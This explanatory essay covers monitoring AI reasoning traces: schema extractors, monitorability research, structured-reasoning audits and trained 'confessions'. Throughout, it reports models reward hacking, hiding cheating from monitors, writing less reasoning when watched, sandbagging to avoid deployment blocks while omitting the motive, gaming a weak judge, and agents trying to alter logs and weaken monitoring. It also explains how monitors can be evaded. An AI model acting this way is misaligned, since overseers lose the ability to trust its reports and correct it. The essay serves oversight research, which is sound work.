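Google treats the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same argument applies to records. If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever an extractor finds an altered test, the model can get the same higher reward by leaving the tests alone or by describing the change in words the extractor doesn't record. When OpenAI used a judge in this way in 2025, its model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. An extractor could be easier to evade than a judge, because wording that gets past a fixed schema once will probably work again.

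Researchers have proposed a way to predict when rewards of this kind do harm. They split the reward into one part that depends on the model's output and another that depends on its trace. The two parts conflict if the highest-scoring output requires reasoning that the trace part penalises, and training then favours hiding that reasoning. A penalty for cheating recorded in the trace creates this conflict in any task where cheating raises the output reward, while a reward for writing the trace in English usually wouldn't.

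Records can also affect training indirectly. Suppose a developer trains two versions of a coding agent, runs each 10,000 times and keeps the one with fewer records of altered checks. The first version cheats 100 times and mentions it in its reasoning 90 times. The second cheats 120 times but mentions it only 60 times, so the developer keeps the second. One such choice puts much less pressure on the traces than thousands of training updates would, but it also favors agents that leave cheating out of their reasoning. Adjusting the training data until the count falls has a similar effect. It would be safer to choose between versions by testing what the agents do, and to use the records to find and investigate problems.

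OpenAI has committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier models. Preventing an accident like Google's also requires checking which text each grader receives.

### Secret and changing schemas

Developers could keep a schema secret so that models can't learn to evade it. Some evidence suggests that models respond to information about monitors. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one trace that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found that training eight models on documents about monitoring led them to obfuscate their reasoning. A published schema could also end up in training data.

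Secrecy doesn't help if the records affect the reward, because the model can learn from the reward which descriptions lower its score. It also doesn't help against a model that writes less whenever it suspects someone is reading.

If the schema is secret, outsiders can't interpret a count of altered checks or test whether the extractor misses a particular kind of change. A company could even narrow its secret definition of an altered check when the count became embarrassing. To limit this, the company could publish a fingerprint of the schema immediately, show the full text to a few auditors, and release it a year later. Anyone could then confirm that the released schema matched the fingerprint, although the public would still have to trust the auditors for that year.

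Changing the schema often would make it harder for models to learn, but counts made under different definitions can't show a trend. A developer could keep a small set of types fixed for counting and rotate the others for detection, testing each new type on a sample of old traces. Models would have the most opportunity to adapt to the fixed types, so a long decline in the counts of those types would need checking against the action logs.

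### Do hard tasks still need written reasoning?

The main reason to expect traces to stay useful is that models have needed written reasoning for hard tasks. AISI's sandbox test gives this some indirect support, because the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

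But many kinds of misconduct need very little reasoning. A person can decide to change an expected value from 19.99 to 20.00 in a few seconds, so even models with a limit of 6 minutes could probably do it without writing anything. To catch acts this simple, overseers depend on models' tendency to think out loud even when they don't have to, which was the other reason Korbak and colleagues gave. Google's accidental penalty weakened that tendency in a single small training run.

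Reasoning traces may be less revealing on harder tasks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with rewards that software can verify, such as points for a correct answer. In its evaluations, harder tasks were consistently less monitorable.

### Can a model keep a long trace clean?

Long traces give a model more opportunities to reveal something by mistake. Suppose a model is trying to avoid a subject and has an independent 1% chance of mentioning it at each step where it might come up. With 200 such steps, the model has only a 13% chance of never mentioning it (0.99²⁰⁰). With only five, the chance is 95%.

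Writing in lowercase or adding a word to every sentence tests a model at every step. Hiding one edit to one file may test it at only a few steps, so OpenAI's low scores could make concealment look harder than it is. However, a model that is still working out how to cheat would have more to hide.

The extractor also has to record the slip. In the 200-step example, 87% of traces contain at least one mention, but an extractor that records each mention with a probability of 55% would catch the model in only about 67% of all traces.

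A model can avoid the problem by writing less, as OpenAI's agents did when they knew about the monitor. OpenAI treats its controllability scores as an early warning and now reports them when it releases new models.

### Training models to write informative traces

If training can make traces less informative, it might also be able to make them more so. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* works out what a monitor needs from a trace. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the trace and *Y* the output. The conditional mutual information is

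*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*),

where *H* measures uncertainty. It is the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already has the prompt. If it is zero, the trace can't help any monitor. If it is above zero, a monitor may still fail, either because it can't extract the information (the paper calls this the information gap) or because it doesn't make the best use of it (elicitation error).

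Extracting records with a schema can lose information beyond what the trace already omits. Suppose half of all runs involve tampering, so learning whether a given run did provides 1 bit of information. If traces mention tampering in 80% of the runs where it happens and never in honest runs, reading them provides about 0.61 bits. If an extractor records 55% of those mentions and invents none, its records provide only about 0.27 bits. A judge that read the traces could in principle use all 0.61 bits, but querying the records cannot recover the mentions the extractor missed.

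*Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, an earlier version of the work, proposes two changes to training. One rewards a model for writing traces that make a monitor as accurate as possible, which requires knowing the right answers. The other needs no labels and rewards mutual information between the trace and the output. In the researchers' most recent experiments, the second method prevented models from hiding their reasoning even during training against a monitor. It also reduced reward hacking when the task's reward was flawed. In the same experiments, models also hid their reasoning without any pressure on the traces, so leaving traces alone may not be enough to keep them informative.

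Neither method guarantees that a trace will contain what an overseer wants to know. "I'll set the expected value to 20.00" predicts the billing agent's edit very well but omits the user's instruction, so a reward for predicting the output might not restore the instruction to the trace. If the monitor were an extractor, the method that rewards the monitor's accuracy would again make an extractor's records a training target. This time it would reward candour, but only about the types in the schema, and only for misconduct the developer already knew how to label.

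Ordinary training can sometimes make traces more monitorable even when developers aren't aiming for that. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found such gains and linked them to models settling into narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. But training on very hard tasks brought almost no gain compared with moderately hard ones, and training with longer contexts may have reduced the gain even where it improved performance. Developers who want agents to work on difficult problems for a long time may therefore get little of this benefit.

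When monitorability was higher, the reasoning and answers tended to attend more to the prompt, and the answers often attended less to the reasoning trace. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this result is a reason not to assume that an answer relied on its trace just because the trace is readable.

OpenAI and Google both acknowledge that their newest models, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, are less monitorable than their predecessors, 凤凰网科技 reports. Taylor and colleagues found that some of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening faster than AISI had expected, and AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

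Even so, some recent misconduct has been clearly visible in reasoning traces, including attempts by OpenAI's agents to alter their own logs and weaken the company's monitoring. An extractor with a type for changes to logs and monitors could have recorded these attempts.

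## Asking the model to write structured reasoning itself

Extraction would be easier if the monitored model wrote its reasoning in a format close to structured records. A form with a field for the file would have made the billing agent name the file instead of writing "that file", and ordinary software could then read the field. But the overseer would rely less on an extractor and more on the model it is meant to check.

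Instructions alone probably won't get a model to write structured reasoning, since OpenAI found that leading reasoning models rarely follow instructions about how to write their traces. Researchers have instead shown ordinary models worked examples or trained models to write this way.

### Reasoning in the form of a program's printout

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, gave a language model the documentation for a Python program without its code, plus a few examples of what the program would print as it ran. The model then had to write the printout for a new question. Each step in the printout has a name, inputs and an output. The program doesn't have to exist, and often couldn't, because a step like "name the sport this phrase comes from" needs general knowledge that the model supplies.

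On 23 varied tasks, one of Anthropic's Claude models averaged 86.4% when reasoning in this structured format and 85.5% with ordinary reasoning. Over 99% of its structured steps were well-formed. Several smaller models did clearly worse with the format than without it.

In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write this way without examples in the prompt. They first fine-tuned it on traces that Claude models had written in the format, covering logic, mathematics and medical calculations. Then they used reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct answer and another for matching the format, which they checked with a simple text pattern.

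Their main test gives the model a patient's notes and asks for a medical score, along with the formula or the list of rules for calculating it. This invented trace uses the format for a score with three rules:

```
Calling analyze_input("Temp 38.6, heart rate 104, white cells 9,000")...
...analyze_input returned ['temp > 38', 'heart rate > 90', 'white cells > 12,000']
Calling evaluate_rule('temp > 38', 38.6)...
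...evaluate_rule returned 1
Calling evaluate_rule('heart rate > 90', 104)...
...evaluate_rule returned 1
Calling sum_rules([1, 1])...
...sum_rules returned 2
```

An audit rule for this task could be:

```
count(evaluate_rule steps) == length(list returned by analyze_input)
```

The trace fails because it lists three rules but evaluates only two. Its answer is still right because the patient's white cell count is normal, so the skipped rule adds no points. Rewarding correct answers would therefore reinforce skipping rules.

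Leng and colleagues also trained a version of the same model to reason in ordinary text:

| Test | Ordinary reasoning | Semi-structured reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medical scores from formulas | 75.9% | 83.6% |
| Medical scores from rules | 38.4% | 43.2% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 77.0% | 75.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 38.4% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten tests | 59.1% | 59.9% |

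The semi-structured format did not hurt performance on average, but the gains came mostly from the medical tasks. Those gains may partly reflect better training examples, because Claude wrote the medical examples for the semi-structured model, while the comparison model learned from the dataset's own solutions. The paper's headline lead of nearly ten points is over other small models that were trained differently.

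### What the audits found

Leng and colleagues wrote their structural audits by hand after studying training examples. On the rule-based scores, 14% of traces failed the check that each rule was evaluated once. The final answer was right in 21% of those traces, compared with 47% of the traces that passed. The most common failure, found in 20% of traces, was adding up the points incorrectly.

These audits detect bad reasoning better than chance, but they miss most wrong answers. About 79% of the traces that skipped a rule had a wrong answer, compared with 57% of all traces. The traces that skipped a rule account for only about a fifth of the wrong answers, because a trace can evaluate every rule and still get one wrong.

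On the formula-based scores, 49% of traces failed an arithmetic check, but they were about as accurate as the traces that passed (84% versus 83%). The check required exact equality, while the test accepted answers within a tolerance. An overseer who treated every failed check as a serious fault would have flagged half the traces with little benefit in finding wrong answers.

A typicality audit needs no handwritten rules and uses only the sequence of step names, not the steps' inputs or outputs. Leng and colleagues fitted several simple statistical models to these sequences and ranked the traces by how probable their sequences were. Some models only counted step names, while others learned which steps tend to follow which. With one of these models, answers to the formula problems were right in 72% of the least typical third of traces and 97% of the most typical third. On the rule problems,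 the corresponding figures were 32% and 57% using counts of step names alone.

This works only if the usual way of reasoning is a good one. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces for the rule problems, the most typical third was less accurate than the least typical third, though the difference could have been due to chance. Typicality would also be of little use for the billing agent, because editing a test and editing billing.py could both appear as "edit_file".

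A structural audit of a coding agent could use the file name, but someone would still have to decide which steps the agent should take. That is much easier for a medical score, whose rules already define the procedure. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) similarly fixes the format of models' reasoning so that researchers can audit it, but only for well-defined computational problems.

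### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Studies of required formats reach different conclusions partly because some require a format for the reasoning and others only for the answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) asked models to solve hard mathematics problems inside a long JSON form, with fields for the approach, each step and its verification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the form, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of tokens. GPT-4o-mini fell by 28 points even with a token limit four times as high.

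When these two weaker models reasoned freely first and filled in the form afterwards, they recovered 80% and 87% of the loss. Stronger models can also lose some accuracy. On competition problems that were difficult even for it, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0%, or seven answers out of 133.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models with shorter forms. All six open models lost accuracy on average, while three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt only asked for a format. One of those three was Haiku 4.5, which probably did so badly in Fan's study because the form was longer, the problems were harder and the number of tokens was limited. An overseer who wants structured reasoning should therefore keep the form short and allow plenty of tokens.

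Asking for a format and enforcing it also have separate effects on accuracy. For the open models in *The Format Tax*, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, while enforcement lowered it by only 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports nearly the reverse for three models. Asking for JSON had effects ranging from a 5.7-point loss to a 3.4-point gain, and enforcement caused the largest losses.

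The proof by Nguyen and colleagues that enforcing a suitable format does no harm applies only when the reasoning is already fixed, which helps to explain the disagreement. When the format restricts the reasoning itself, accuracy rises if the restriction mostly removes bad lines of reasoning and falls if it mostly removes good ones. In a simple letter puzzle where six models reasoned freely and a second model wrote out the answer, enforcing the answer's format raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points for all six.

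Formatting only the answer is therefore safer for accuracy, but it leaves the reasoning as free text. The structured part is then an account the model writes after deciding.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write such an account of its own conduct. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report called a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including implicit ones, says whether it followed each, and notes anything it was unsure about. The billing agent's confession should list the ban on touching the tests and admit to breaking it.

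During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why this should favour honesty even if the model can fool the judge. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a hack has a 50% chance, so hacking earns more reward on average. A false denial in the confession might also succeed half the time, but an admission will probably succeed more often, because the model can point to the line of code that contains the hack, which is easy to verify.

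OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly missed the errors. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but the model admitted its failures increasingly often, until it confessed to nearly all of them.

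In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing an average of 4.4% of the time. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all responses, including the well-behaved ones. If the model misbehaved in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to genuine confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a mistake.

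In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that confessions improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one sandbagging test. The model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out that it was trying to stay below a score that would block its deployment. The researchers consider these cases borderline, but the missing motive is the most important part for an overseer.

They also gave monitors the confession instead of the trace, or both together. In many tests, monitors did worse with the confession than with the trace, though confessions sometimes helped. Many of these tests check whether a hint influenced the model, which confessions aren't designed to reveal. A confession covers only the questions on its form, so like a closed schema, it can miss a problem nobody thought to ask about. Its main advantage over extraction is that it works even when the model has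 written no reasoning trace.

Other researchers have found that honesty can carry over from easy cases to harder ones. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit simple factual errors when asked. When questioned, the same models then admitted to objectives that the researchers had told them to pursue secretly. This questioning detected the objectives with an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0 before the training. A model that had developed a secret aim by itself might be less willing to admit it. Agents can also report their own misbehavior while they work. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 to do this, which cut undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%.

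### When the form doesn't drive the decision

Software can read a well-formed step almost perfectly, so structured reasoning removes many of the errors that extractors make with free text. But a model can write well-formed steps and still base its decision on something else.

Cohen and Cohen demonstrated this with a step that compares two sports, one linked to a player and one to an action. They deleted the first sport from the step's inputs, which should have made the comparison impossible. The model was still right 98.4% of the time, about the same as before, because the missing sport appeared elsewhere in the trace. When they ran the step on its stated input alone, its output matched the original only 56.8% of the time.

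They had broken that step on purpose. Of 25 ordinary steps from language tasks, only three showed clear signs of depending on something other than their stated inputs, and one of those may have been an artefact of the test. The labels on most steps in those tasks therefore seem fairly reliable.

Checklists did worse in a larger study. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 open models fill in a structured form and then give a decision that followed from it by a fixed rule. In one task, the models graded a chemistry answer by marking items true or false, and the grade was the sum of the points for the true items. The researchers then changed the form and asked for the decision again.

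Requiring the decision to match the form both before and after the edit lowered the match rate by roughly 20 points on three of the four tasks. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, did worst at tracing the steps of a short program. Its answer matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but matched both the original and the edited trace in only 16%. It could probably work out the answer directly from the program. Ignoring a false edit is sensible if the goal is the right answer, but it means an overseer can't assume the written steps produced that answer.

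One remedy is to have the model pass its form to a program that computes the decision, which reduced the gap to below 3 points in most cases. This ensures that the decision depends on the form, but a model could still choose a grade first and then mark the items to produce it. The remedy also works only when a fixed rule leads from the form to the decision, which is rarely true of a coding agent's choices.

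Training can also help, though unevenly. Somov and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers that followed the edited form. The share of cases where its decision matched both versions rose from 52% to 73% on chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 29% on fact-checking. Stronger instructions had inconsistent effects. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead trained models so that the information behind an answer had to pass through the reasoning trace. This made shortcuts and reward hacking more visible in the trace, including on code repair tasks.

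### Training on the form

Rewarding a format puts some training pressure on the trace, though the reward that Leng and colleagues used checked only the syntax, not the content of each slot. *InftyThink+* (2026), which trains models to reason in rounds with a summary after each, uses no format reward. A model that breaks the format can't finish the task, so the ordinary reward already discourages breaking it. The paper also warns that an explicit format reward could encourage superficial template matching.

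Rewarding a model for passing the audits would be riskier. Leng and colleagues suggest that audit results could help train future reward models. But a model could pass the audit for skipped rules by writing an "evaluate_rule" line for each rule without evaluating any of them. More traces would then pass, but the audit would be a less reliable check on the model's reasoning.

Confessions avoid some of this because their reward applies to a separate text. They also don't need labels showing whether the model misbehaved, so Barak and colleagues propose using them throughout reinforcement learning. This should keep models from learning to be candid only in obvious safety tests. But the training still changes the weights the model uses for the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this could harm the model's ordinary performance, and puts the honest reporter in a separate add-on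 that is inactive while the main model works.

An overseer can check a confession against the action log, as with extracted records, and treat any omission as a reason to investigate.
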